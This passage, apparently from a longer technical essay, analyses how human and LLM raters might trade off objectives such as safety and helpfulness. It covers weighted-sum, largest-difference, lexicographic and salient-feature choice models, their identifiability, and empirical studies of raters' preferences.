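The sum is positive exactly when $w_1|d_1| > w_2|d_2|$, which is also when objective 1 has the larger weighted difference. If the two sides are equal, both rules give a tie. So if neither rater makes mistakes, no pair can distinguish a rater who adds the weighted differences from one who looks only at the larger one.

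The analyst can learn the ratio of the weights without knowing which rule the rater follows. Suppose an error-free rater prefers the refusal in the email pair, which is 3 points safer and 2 points less helpful. Then $w_{safe}/w_{help}$ is above 2/3. If the same rater prefers the painkiller answer that gives the dose, which is 4 points more helpful and 1 point less safe, the ratio is below 4. More conflict pairs narrow the interval. The analyst can't learn more than the ratio from the choices, because doubling both weights would leave every choice the same.

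Whether mistakes break the equivalence depends on where they occur. If the weighted gaps are 5 in A's favour and 4 in B's, a Bradley-Terry rater who adds them picks A with probability σ(5 − 4) = 0.731. A rater who correctly finds the larger gap and then makes a noisy comparison on that objective picks A with probability σ(5) = 0.993. But if the rater finds the larger gap by softmax selection on the weighted gaps and then compares without error, the probability is again σ(5 − 4), and it matches the adding rater's for every conflict pair. Only pairs without a conflict can distinguish these two raters, because the adding rater sometimes makes mistakes on them and the other never does.

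### Three objectives break the tie

Suppose the weights are equal and A is 3 points more accurate than B, 2 points less clear and 2 points less safe, so $d = (3, -2, -2)$. The largest-difference rule picks A because the accuracy difference is the largest. A rater who adds the differences gets −1 and picks B.

The rules disagree on one pair in eight if the three weighted differences are independent and uniform over the same range centered on zero. After a pair is rescaled so that the difference with the largest absolute value is +1, the other two are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the rules disagree only if those two add up to less than −1. That region is a triangle of area 1/2 in a square of area 4.

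Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice*, study a version with an extra parameter. Their decision maker prefers a new option to the current one if

$$\max_k d_k + M \min_k d_k > 0,$$

so the largest gain must be more than $M$ times the largest loss. With $M = 1$ this is the largest-difference rule with unit weights, at least for conflict pairs. With $M = 1.5$, a gain of 3 doesn't justify a loss of 2.5, but the reverse exchange fails too, and the rule prefers neither option. Someone who has to answer would need a further rule.

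The paper reports that its rule disagreed with a weighted sum on 86.5% of pairs in a simulation of 5,000 random pairs with three attributes and $M = 1.5$. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rule. If the differences are independent and equally likely to be gains or losses, all three point the same way in a quarter of pairs. The two rules agree on those pairs, so they should disagree on at most about 75%. A second simulation recovered $M$ from choices with an average error of 0.038. The simulated agents followed the rule, so this shows that $M$ can be recovered if people choose this way. The paper has no human data on whether they do.

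With three objectives, what an analyst can infer about the weights from a verdict depends on the rule. If the rater picks the first answer when $d = (3, -2, -2)$, the largest-difference rule implies that $w_1$ is more than 2/3 of $w_2$ and more than 2/3 of $w_3$, while a weighted sum implies that $w_1$ is more than 4/3 of the average of $w_2$ and $w_3$.

### A cycle, and what causes it

Take three answers with scores on accuracy, clarity and safety, measured relative to answer C:

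- A: 1, 1, −4
- B: −2, 3, −2
- C: 0, 0, 0

| Pair | Differences, first answer minus second | Largest difference picks | Equal-weight sum picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (3, −2, −2) | A | B |
| B and C | (−2, 3, −2) | B | C |
| C and A | (−1, −1, 4) | C | C |

The largest-difference rater always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The totals for A, B and C are −2, −1 and 0, so the rater who adds ranks C first, then B, then A. No weighted sum can reproduce the cycle.

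A rater can have such a cycle without ignoring anything, as Tversky (1969) shows in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. In his "additive difference model", a person converts each score difference into an advantage or disadvantage $\phi_k(d_k)$, adds these up, and picks the first option if the total is positive. Each $\phi_k$ is continuous and increasing, and changing the sign of $d_k$ changes only the sign of $\phi_k(d_k)$. He proved that with three or more objectives, preferences of this kind are transitive only if every $\phi_k$ is a straight line, which makes the model a weighted sum. With two objectives, the functions can be curved, but they must be identical up to a change of unit.

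Suppose a rater raises the size of each weighted difference to a power $p$, keeps the sign, and adds the results. At $p = 1$ this is the weighted sum, and as $p$ grows it approaches the largest-difference rule. With two objectives, $p$ doesn't affect the choice, since raising two positive numbers to the same power doesn't change which is larger. It can affect the choice when there are three objectives. For the pair (3, −2, −2), the rater switches from B to A when $p$ passes 1.71. At $p = 2$ the gain counts for 9 and the losses for 8, and the rater's choices form the whole cycle in the table even though the rater uses all three objectives on every pair.

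The theorem also explains the cycles under fixed selection. That model's choice probability minus one half is a sum of terms $\pi_k(\sigma(\beta_k d_k) - \tfrac12)$, so its majority verdicts follow an additive difference model. Dan's curves for helpfulness and safety level off at 0.35 and 0.15, and no change of unit can make them match. This is why he could have a cycle with only two objectives, which would be impossible if his shares were equal. With three objectives, the curvature of σ allows cycles whatever the shares are.

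### Going through the objectives in order

A lexicographic rater ranks the objectives by priority. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) describes the rule as sequential, because the person looks at one attribute at a time, and noncompensatory, because an advantage on a less important attribute never makes up for a disadvantage on a more important one. If safety ranks first and helpfulness second, the rater picks the safer answer and compares helpfulness only when the two answers are equally safe.

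Suppose safety and helpfulness are the only objectives, and each is scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10. A weighted sum that gives safety 11 times the weight of helpfulness makes the same choices as a rater who compares safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties, because one point of safety outweighs the largest possible gap in helpfulness. A ratio of 1,100 would produce the same choices. The analyst can learn the order and that the ratio is above 10, but a fitted ratio of 37 would reflect the fitting method more than the rater. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) points out that no single reward function can represent a lexicographic order on a continuous two-dimensional scale, but this limit doesn't apply to these whole-number scores.

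On a fine scale, two answers almost never have exactly the same safety score, so under the strict rule safety would decide nearly everything. Tversky's lexicographic semiorder adds a threshold ε, and the rater goes by the first objective only if the difference on it exceeds ε. In his example, an employer prefers the more intelligent applicant, but goes by experience if the two applicants' IQs differ by 3 points or less. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) extends the idea into a general model of choice and characterises that model by conditions on observable choices.

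Thresholds can produce a cycle with two objectives and no errors. Suppose three answers have safety and helpfulness scores of (2, 6), (3, 4) and (4, 2), and the safety threshold is 1. The first beats the second and the second beats the third, because the safety scores in each pair differ by no more than the threshold, so helpfulness decides. But the third beats the first, because it is 2 points safer. Neither a weighted sum nor the largest-difference rule can produce a cycle with two objectives.

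Tversky estimated thresholds from choices between hypothetical college applicants, each with percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The ten profiles were evenly spaced, and in every pair the more intellectually able applicant scored lower on the other two. All three differences therefore grew in proportion, so an error-free rater who added them up would prefer the more intellectually able applicant either in every pair or in none. A rater with a threshold would switch preference once the two profiles were far enough apart.

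For each possible threshold, he counted the choices against ability when the profiles differed by that much or less, and the choices in favour of ability when they differed by that much or more. For one student the count was highest at 9 percentile points. That threshold accounts for 28 of the student's 38 choices between profiles that were not exactly 9 points apart. Seven more pairs were exactly 9 points apart, and these count as fitting whichever profile the student chose. This is a rough fit to one person, but the method needs only pairwise choices and known scores.

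Hüyük and colleagues give a version with errors. On objective $k$, the rater finds A significantly better with probability $\sigma(\beta_k(d_k - \varepsilon_k))$ and significantly worse with probability $\sigma(\beta_k(-d_k - \varepsilon_k))$. Otherwise the rater moves on to the next objective. If $q_j$ is the chance that objective $j$ doesn't discriminate, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_k \sigma\big(\beta_k(d_k - \varepsilon_k)\big) \prod_{j<k} q_j.$$

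A difference equal to the threshold counts as significant half the time. The rater may also reach the end of the list undecided. The noisy model can still produce a cycle. Suppose three options score (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2), all thresholds and sensitivities equal 1, and a coin toss settles the undecided cases. The rater then prefers the first option to the second 53% of the time, the second to the third 53% of the time, and the third to the first 56% of the time.

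They applied the model to liver transplants in the United States, using about 2.45 million comparisons implied by which patient got each organ in 2019. The two measures were need, based on expected survival without a transplant, and benefit, the expected number of days gained from one. Under a single linear reward, one day of need was worth 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. The lexicographic model put need first. When two patients' need differed by less than about 65 days, benefit could determine the choice, but beyond that almost no benefit could make up for the difference.

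This order matches the allocation process. A score of each patient's sickness determines who gets the first offer, and clinicians may then decline an organ to wait for one that would benefit the patient more. The order therefore describes how an institution works, not necessarily how any one clinician thinks. It is still more useful to an auditor than the constant rate, which wrongly implies that a large enough benefit could always outweigh need.

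In a lexicographic model, choices reveal an order and a set of thresholds. The thresholds are in the same units as the scores, so the analyst can report them directly ("safety decides when the gap is more than 2 points"). Objectives low in the order are hard to learn about because the rater seldom considers them. If each objective fails to discriminate in 30% of pairs, independently of the others, the rater considers the third in only 9% of pairs. Hüyük and colleagues also survey methods that learn a fixed order of known attributes and methods that learn a tree, where the next attribute to check depends on the results of earlier comparisons.

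Birnbaum (2010) tested whether people use such rules. In four studies, most participants integrated attributes, and very few showed the cycles predicted by the priority heuristic, a variant of the lexicographic semiorder.

### Eliminating by aspects

In Tversky's (1972) *Elimination by aspects*, each option either has or lacks each aspect. The person selects an aspect, eliminates every option without it, and repeats this until one option is left. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, explain that an aspect can also be defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale, such as a price below some limit. "Scores at least 7 on safety" would be such an aspect.

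In elimination by aspects, the person selects aspects at random, with probability proportional to their weights, so the same person can choose differently on different occasions. Kohli and Jedidi quote Tversky's view that the choice at any given moment is "entirely deterministic", because only the order of aspects is random. They prove that elimination by aspects is equivalent to a lexicographic rule with a random order. Each aspect gets a random utility from an extreme-value distribution, as in the derivation of the logit, and the person considers the aspects from highest utility to lowest.

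With two options, shared aspects drop out. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give the resulting formula, from a book by the psychologist Frank Restle:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{v(\text{aspects only A has})}{v(\text{aspects only A has}) + v(\text{aspects only B has})},$$

where $v$ is the total weight. Suppose one answer about the wall socket has full instructions, with weight 3, and the other has a warning about the power, with weight 2. Both are polite. The rater picks the first 60% of the time, however much weight politeness has.

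From that 60%, the analyst can learn that instructions have 1.5 times the weight of the warning. These weights give the relative chances that the rater selects each aspect, not how much of one would make up for lacking the other. A Bradley-Terry rater whose utilities for the two aspects are log 3 and log 2 also picks the first answer 60% of the time, so the two models can't be told apart using only pairs in which each answer has one aspect that the other lacks. A third answer with both the instructions and the warning would help, because the eliminating rater always prefers it to an answer with the instructions alone, and the Bradley-Terry rater sometimes doesn't.

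### Adding up the few most salient features

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, combine selection with addition. For each pair of items $i$ and $j$, a selection function $\tau(i,j)$ returns the set of features that the person uses. The person then applies a weighted sum to those features only:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k \in \tau(i,j)} w_k d_k\Big).$$

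If τ always returns every feature, this is the ordinary weighted-sum model. Bower and Balzano assume that the analyst knows τ and the feature scores, and needs to estimate only the weights.

Bower and Balzano's main example is the top-$t$ rule, which selects the $t$ features whose values vary most between the two items. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so for a pair the rule selects the features with the $t$ largest absolute differences. The selection does not depend on the weights. The values need comparable units, and Bower and Balzano standardise each feature before applying the rule.

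When $t = 1$, the choice probability is $\sigma(w_k d_k)$ for the one selected feature, so $w_k$ is a sensitivity that determines how reliably the person picks the better item on that feature. Two people with different positive weights therefore have the same majority preference on every pair. To treat the weights as rates of exchange, Bower and Balzano further assume that a person able to rank all the items at once would use every feature, with these same weights.

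Fitting the model is easy if τ is known. The analyst sets the differences on each pair's unselected features to zero, then runs a logistic regression without an intercept. The negative log-likelihood is convex, so any local minimum an optimiser finds is a best fit.

#### When the weights are identifiable

Let $x_{ij}$ be the vector of differences after the zeros are inserted. Bower and Balzano prove that the weights are identifiable if and only if these vectors span the $K$-dimensional space. Because σ is strictly increasing, weights $w$ and $w'$ give the same choice probabilities exactly when $w - w'$ is orthogonal to every $x_{ij}$. A nonzero vector orthogonal to every $x_{ij}$ exists exactly when the $x_{ij}$ do not span the space.

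Suppose the data contain three kinds of pair, with differences in accuracy, clarity and safety of (4, −1, 2), (1, 3, −2) and (−5, 2, 1). These differences span three dimensions, so a weighted-sum model has identifiable weights. Under the top-1 rule, the differences become (4, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (−5, 0, 0). Safety is never the largest difference, so its weight can't be identified from any number of answers. Under the top-2 rule, all three weights are identifiable again.

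Selection can also help identify the weights. In the cycle above, the three difference vectors add up to zero, so they span only two dimensions and can't identify a weighted sum. The top-1 rule turns them into (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 4), which span all three dimensions.

#### How many answers it takes

The main theorem bounds the error when pairs are drawn uniformly at random. Let $m$ be the number of answers, $D$ the largest single difference that survives selection, and $b$ the largest total $|\sum_k w_k x_k|$ for any pair. Let ρ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $xx^T$ over pairs. It is positive exactly when the weights are identifiable, and it is small when the selected differences barely vary in some direction. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the maximum-likelihood estimate, restricted to weights that keep every total within $b$, satisfies

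$$\|\hat w - w\| \le \frac{4(1+e^b)^2}{\rho\, e^b} \sqrt{\frac{(3D^2K + 4D\sqrt K)\log(4K/\delta)}{6m}},$$

provided that

$$m \ge \max\left\{\frac{(3D^2K + 4D\sqrt K)\log(4K/\delta)}{6},\; \frac{8\log(2K/\delta)(6\eta + \rho\zeta)}{3\rho^2}\right\}.$$

Here η and ζ measure how far individual pairs differ from the average pair. The error falls with the square root of the number of answers. It grows roughly as $e^b$, because a rater who almost always picks the same item reveals little about how much better it is.

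The bound is too loose for planning a study. With three objectives that each decide a third of the pairs, and all selected differences and weights equal to 1, the formula requires about 5.4 million answers to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The usual large-sample approximation for logistic regression gives about 12,000. Bower and Balzano's simulations also show a gap between the bound and the actual error, although both fall at the same rate.

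In the single-feature case, each answer gives information about only one weight, so the objective that decides the fewest pairs limits the accuracy. In the best case, every objective decides an equal share of the pairs, and the number of answers needed for a given accuracy grows as $K^2 \log K$. It grows as $K \log K$ when each answer gives information about every weight and the theorem's other quantities stay constant.

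#### If the analyst has the wrong selection function

All of this depends on knowing τ. Suppose a top-1 rater with every weight equal to 1 judges three pairs, with differences of (3, −2, −2), (−2, 3, −2) and (−2, −2, 3). In each pair, the rater picks the first answer with probability σ(3) = 0.953. An analyst who assumes that the rater adds up all three objectives will find a perfect fit with every weight equal to −3, which wrongly implies that the rater dislikes accuracy, clarity and safety. The span condition holds under both assumptions, so each gives a unique set of weights.

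Bower and Balzano ran simulations with ten features. When the data came from a top-1 rater, a model fitted with all ten features had an error that more answers did not reduce. Estimates were very sensitive to the assumed $t$ when the true $t$ was 1. When the true $t$ was 3, assuming 2 or 4 gave similar errors, and assuming 1 gave the largest error.

Their strongest real example concerns the shapes of legislative districts. The political scientists Aaron Kaufman, Gary King and Mayya Komisarchik had asked people which of two districts was more compact, and had separately collected full rankings. Bower and Balzano trained on 5,150 answers about 94 pairs, with 27 features per district, and used the rankings for validation and testing. The best value of $t$ was 2. Among 48 triples of districts, 17 violated strong stochastic transitivity and 3 violated the moderate version (the third probability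 must be at least the smaller of the other two). None violated the weak version, so none contained a majority cycle.

In one triple, everyone found A more compact than B, and 67% found B more compact than C, but only 70% chose A over C. One explanation is that A and B differ obviously on one feature, while B and C look alike and require closer study. However, each pair had only about 55 answers on average, so the standard error is up to 7 percentage points, and some of the 17 violations could be sampling error.

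The top-2 model predicted rankings better than the all-feature model on six of seven test sets, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. On the two sets with rankings from 298 and 103 people, tau rose from 0.09 to 0.14 and from 0.18 to 0.26. The larger gains, such as 0.06 to 0.42, came from sets ranked by four undergraduates. The result favours selection for predicting these judgements, but it is weaker evidence about the weights. Two of the 27 features were never selected by the top-2 rule in any training pair. By the span condition, the training answers contain no information about the weights of these two features, and the fit's penalty on large weights sets them to zero.

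In the second dataset, people compared pairs of shoes and said which was more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable. With nearly a thousand image features, the top-$t$ and all-feature models differed in accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points on any test. No three shoes had all their pairs compared, so Bower and Balzano couldn't check for intransitivity.

They chose $t$ for the districts using full rankings, which most preference datasets don't have. For the shoes they had only held-out pairs, and across ten random splits of the "comfort" data the best $t$ ranged from 40 to 950. They leave it to future work to learn the selection function from data.

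## What is known about how raters decide

Several of the rules above can fit the same choices, so researchers have looked for other evidence of how people decide. They have asked raters to explain their choices, collected scores on each criterion alongside the overall verdict, altered one feature of an answer, and tracked where raters look. The most detailed accounts come from people deciding which of two patients should get a donated kidney.

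### Thresholds, priorities and changes of rule

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public and encouraged them to explain their reasoning as they decided three transplant cases. Each case described two patients by six features: expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The first case was tailored to each participant so that two features they considered relevant favoured different patients. The other two cases were the same for everyone, and people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. Participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

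Participants ignored many differences between patients. Most considered working hours irrelevant, even when the gap was large. Seven ignored a difference on a feature they did consider relevant because the gap was small. One of them, P18, ignored a two-year gap in waiting time and based the decision on a five-year gap in life expectancy. Three participants, again including P18, treated patients with one dependent and patients with two as equal because they cared only whether a patient had any. In total, half the participants used thresholds or treated a feature non-linearly in some other way.

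An analyst can accommodate the rule about dependents by rescoring the feature as "none" or "some" and then fitting a weighted sum. Rescoring doesn't work for a rater who ignores small gaps. Suppose three patients have waited 0, 2 and 4 years, and the rater ignores any gap of less than three years. The new scores would have to be equal for 0 and 2, and for 2 and 4, and therefore for 0 and 4, which the rater does distinguish. To model this rater, the analyst needs a rule that works on differences, such as Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, and the rater's preferences may be cyclic.

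P4 described almost exactly such a rule, in which years of life came first and dependents counted only if the patients were close on that. P3 was more flexible. This participant cared about waiting time, but would put a new arrival with a year to live ahead of someone who had waited ten years and needed the kidney less.

In difficult cases, eight participants gave a single feature as the reason for their decision, and four added up points for each patient. Some changed their rule between cases. In the second case, P15 counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, with extra weight on dependents and years of life. In the third case the points were tied, and P15 went by the most important feature alone. P13 thought the positives and negatives in the third case cancelled out, so chose the patient who had waited longest. P13 seems to have weighed the features first and selected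 one only when weighing didn't produce an answer, a process that neither the weighted-sum model nor the selection model describes.

Four participants also changed their minds about which features were relevant. P13 first said that working hours shouldn't matter, but in the second case considered them as a sign of quality of life. Anyone who fits one set of weights to a whole session assumes that the rater doesn't change their mind in this way.

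These accounts are evidence against fixed selection, in which the size of a difference doesn't affect whether the rater attends to it. They are less useful for distinguishing selection from weighing. P17 reported giving waiting time more weight in the third case because the patients were closer on the other features. Pair-dependent selection predicts this, since smaller differences elsewhere leave more attention for waiting time. But a rater who added up all the features with constant weights would also find that waiting time decided more cases when the other differences were small, and might well call this giving it more weight. The eight single-feature explanations are also ambiguous, because a rater who adds up all the features will still give only one as the reason if it is the only one that favours the winner.

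At the end of the interview, participants rated how well five descriptions of decision strategies matched their own. Many picked adding up weighted features as the best match, although twice as many had used a single feature to explain a difficult decision as had used points. They could say which features had more weight, but not how much more. Many also confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as policy. The interviewers may have encouraged this by asking them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that designs allocation rules. Three cases per person are also too few to check anyone's account against their choices.

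### Fitting the rules to choices

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) used far more choices per person. Its data came from an earlier kidney study in which 15 people compared patients on four features and gave about 383 usable answers each. Another 40 people compared patients on five features and gave about 330 each.

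Their model has two stages. It first edits each feature of each patient, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", and then compares the patients by a fixed rule. In the probabilistic version they fitted, this rule adds up the edited features:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \big[h_k(a_k) - h_k(b_k)\big]\Big),$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the two patients' values on feature $k$, and $h_k$ is an editing function learned from the person's choices. If every $h_k$ is a straight line, this is the weighted-sum model. An editing function can also depend on another feature of the same patient, so that years of life gained might count only for patients without dependents.

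The researchers also simulated five decision-makers, each making 1,000 comparisons using rules from the interviews. The table gives each model's average accuracy in predicting held-out choices.

| Model | 15 people, four features | 40 people, five features | Five simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression on differences) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
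| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural network as the utility | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The two-stage model was 4 percentage points more accurate than the weighted sum on the simulated decision-makers, but at most 1 point more accurate on real people. The low figures in the last row are due to the neural network, not the Bradley-Terry rule, because the logistic regression also uses that rule.

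For one real participant, the fitted editing functions suggest that having any dependents mattered much more than how many, and that years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. The two-stage model predicted 78% of this person's choices and the weighted sum 76%, with standard deviations of 4 to 5 percentage points. The interviews make such thresholds plausible, but this person's choices barely favour them over the constant trade-offs of a weighted sum.

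Even a large advantage for the two-stage model would not have shown that people add up features. One of the simulated decision-makers prefers the patient with dependents, breaking ties first by years of life to gain and then by time spent waiting. As with the whole-number safety scores, a weighted sum can produce the same choices if the weights are far enough apart, so an additive model can fit the choices of someone who doesn't add up features.

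The two-stage model can't fit everyone, though. It was the most accurate model for four of the five simulated decision-makers, and the exception was one that counts how many features favour each patient. The count depends on who is ahead on each feature and not on how far ahead, and it can produce cycles. The fitted model rules cycles out because it gives each patient a single utility. Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a set of axioms, one of which requires the probability of choosing A over C to be a function of the probabilities for A over B and B over C. They point out that this axiom doesn't by itself assume a single utility, but they prove that it implies one when combined with two of their other axioms.

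Fixed selection, pair-dependent selection, and rules that ignore small differences generally violate that axiom. None of these was among the models they compared, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures whether people select or weigh. Bower and Balzano's study of legislative districts came closer to a direct test because it compared a sum of the two most salient features with a sum of all the features.

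### Overall choices beside criterion scores

If raters score each option on each criterion as well as choosing between options, the analyst doesn't have to guess how they judged each one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu et al., 2026) analyses such data from clinicians who compared language models' answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote each answer. The clinicians also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores for unsafe or misleading content. The dataset has 26,804 preferences from at least 736 clinicians, and the analysis of individual choices covers the 5,168 comparisons with complete data.

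Elhassan and colleagues report how often the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one, and how often it scored no higher. Subtracting gives the share of ties:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

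They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, partly because the chosen answer scored no higher on harmlessness in 46% of comparisons, but nearly all of those were ties. When clinicians scored two answers differently on harmlessness, they preferred the safer one 93% of the time. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer scored no higher on any of the safety criteria. In those cases the clinician must have chosen based on something else, or on a difference too small to show on a five-point scale. Even a clinician who always put safety first would need some other way to settle ties.

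Raters chose against harmlessness in 4% of comparisons, but we can't infer how much weight they gave it without knowing how often the other criteria opposed it. If that happened in 5% of comparisons, raters chose against harmlessness in four out of five conflicts, compared with one in ten if it happened in 40%.

The scores may also agree with the choices because of a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the score on every criterion. A clinician who liked an answer for its clarity might also score it as safer. The preference would have caused part of the safety score, but a regression would treat that part as a cause of the preference.

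Elhassan and colleagues also used logistic regression to predict the clinicians' choices from different groups of features. They measured fit by McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$, which here is 0 for a model that does no better than a coin toss and 1 for perfect prediction. It was 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness scores, 0.588 for length, clarity and completeness (which they call surface features), and 0.0002 for signs of refusal or of referring the patient elsewhere. Dividing each figure by the total, they attribute 48.3% of the explained preference to safety and 51.6% to surface features.

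These shares aren't weights, because the two main groups of features overlap heavily. Their figures add up to 1.139, but a model with all the features reached only 0.731. Adding all the other features improves the fit by 0.18 when starting from the safety scores and by 0.14 when starting from the surface features. The regressions can't assign the remaining 0.41 to either group. Completeness may also belong with safety, since an incomplete medical answer can leave out a warning sign. The safety share varied by specialty, from 33.6% in urology to 45.9% in internal medicine, but that could reflect the answers the clinicians compared as much as their priorities.

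A regression like this would give the same result for some clinicians who select one criterion per comparison as for clinicians who weigh both. Suppose a clinician goes by safety alone 70% of the time and by clarity alone 30% of the time, with a sensitivity of 3 on each, and the two answers always differ by one point on both criteria. If the same answer is better on both, the clinician picks it 95.3% of the time. If the criteria conflict, the clinician picks the safer answer 68.1% of the time. A weighted sum with weights of 1.88 for safety and 1.12 for clarity gives the same percentages, and therefore the same pseudo-$R^2$.

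Pairs with unequal differences would distinguish the two descriptions, as they did for Chloe. A five-point scale allows such pairs, so data of this kind could be used to test them. A single measure of fit can't distinguish the descriptions because it averages over all the pairs.

Regressions on language models' judgments raise the same problem. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. It then excluded two models with severe position bias. When two of the remaining 19 disagreed about which response was better, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute judgments analysed. For one pair about home workouts, the 19 models split 8 to 11 on which response was better. All 19 judged the same response more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers judged the other more insightful. The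 models may have weighed specificity and insight differently, or each may have considered only one of them.

Cao and colleagues explain such splits by differences in priorities. They fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices. Each model's weights were highly reproducible between two halves of the data (0.911 to 0.986, where 1 is perfect), but the average correlation between different models' weights was only 0.609. This is good evidence that the models differ in some stable way, but not that they weigh attributes, because a weighted sum fitted to a rater who selects rather than weighs will also give the same weights each time if the mix of pairs stays the same. Cao and colleagues interpret the weights as a description of behaviour, not of internal computation.

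Better predictions don't guarantee better weights. With a written list of criteria, one small model's choices agreed more often with a set of reference labels, but its fitted weights moved further from those that best predicted the labels.

Seven people also judged 23 selected cases. On the 21 cases where the language models had disagreed, pairs of people agreed on 92.8% of attribute judgments but only 57.6% of overall choices. If this holds more widely, raters disagree mostly about what matters and much less about what each answer is like. An analyst could then reasonably use one set of scores for all raters. But the cases were few and hand-picked, and the high average agreement may hide disagreement on the attributes that matter most. Among language models that chose different winners, agreement was 91.5% on harmfulness but only 64.2% on factual accuracy.

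Other datasets with separate judgments on each criterion are too small or too aggregated to help much. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared coding answers on seven dimensions and overall, which produced 72 sets of judgments. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) relates attribute scores to which explanation was preferred, but first averages the scores of three annotators, which removes any differences in how they judged an attribute.

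### Reversing which answer is longer

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by changing one feature of the answers and collecting new verdicts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *JudgmentBench*. They prompted a language model to produce excellent, good and intermediate versions of its work on 30 legal tasks, and recruited 51 lawyers to judge them. For each task, a lawyer either compared the versions in pairs or scored them on a rubric written by legal experts. Nobody did both for the same task, so a lawyer's preference can't be linked to that lawyer's own criterion scores.

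The lawyers' pairwise preferences matched the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time, and their rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual rubric criteria were ties, so the preferences may have captured differences that the criteria missed. But the version meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so the lawyers may simply have preferred longer answers.

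Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 comparisons with a new version of the weaker answer that reversed the difference in length. If the original was 400 words shorter than the excellent answer, for example, the new version was about 400 words longer. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the comparison changed. The excellent answer originally won 20.3 percentage points more often than chance. Under these assumptions, length accounts for 13.3 of those points, or about 66%. The 95% confidence interval for this share is wide, from about 44% to 94%, because there were so few lawyers. The rewritten answers may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case some of the effect attributed to length is due to substance.

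The 66% is a share of an advantage over chance, not a share of comparisons or a rate of exchange between length and quality. A selection model fits the same two win rates if length alone decides 27% of the verdicts and the excellent answer wins 60% of the rest. A weighted sum fits them if being longer adds 0.56 to an answer's utility and being excellent adds 0.30. Both models fit exactly because each has two free parameters and there are only two win rates to match. As a result, 66%, 27% and "nearly twice as much as quality" can all be truthful answers to how much length counted.

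The lawyers' preferences changed little with the size of the length difference. In the original comparisons, they preferred the better version 64.0% of the time when the gap was at most 337 words and 65.7% of the time when it was at least 962 words. If each extra word added a constant amount of utility, the preference should have grown more. The lawyers seem to have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. A rater who sometimes selects length as the criterion and then reliably picks the longer answer would behave this way, and so would one who adds up the criteria but treats "longer" as a yes-or-no feature.

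### Reasons given afterwards, and where raters look

Raters' explanations may not be reliable evidence of which objective decided a verdict. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then justified their choices. Four times each, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't detect the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One person had picked an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

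The experiment shows that people can sincerely give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with their choice. Justifications for undetected swaps did not differ in length or timing from justifications for real choices. Some of them drew on the answer the person had really chosen, so the original reasons had not always disappeared. The experiment doesn't show that people's reasons for their real choices are false. Its participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, whereas the people in the kidney interviews explained themselves as they decided.

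The format of the question can also affect the reasons raters report. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. After each choice, the rater picked one reason from a menu: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. Every rater therefore appears to have selected a single objective, even one who weighed accuracy against concision.

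The same study recorded how people read by blurring the text and revealing it only under the mouse pointer. Raters tended to skip the later parts of the answers. If a safety warning comes in the last paragraph, an analyst who treats the scores as known will record a difference in safety that many raters never saw, and will underestimate how much they care about safety when they do see it.

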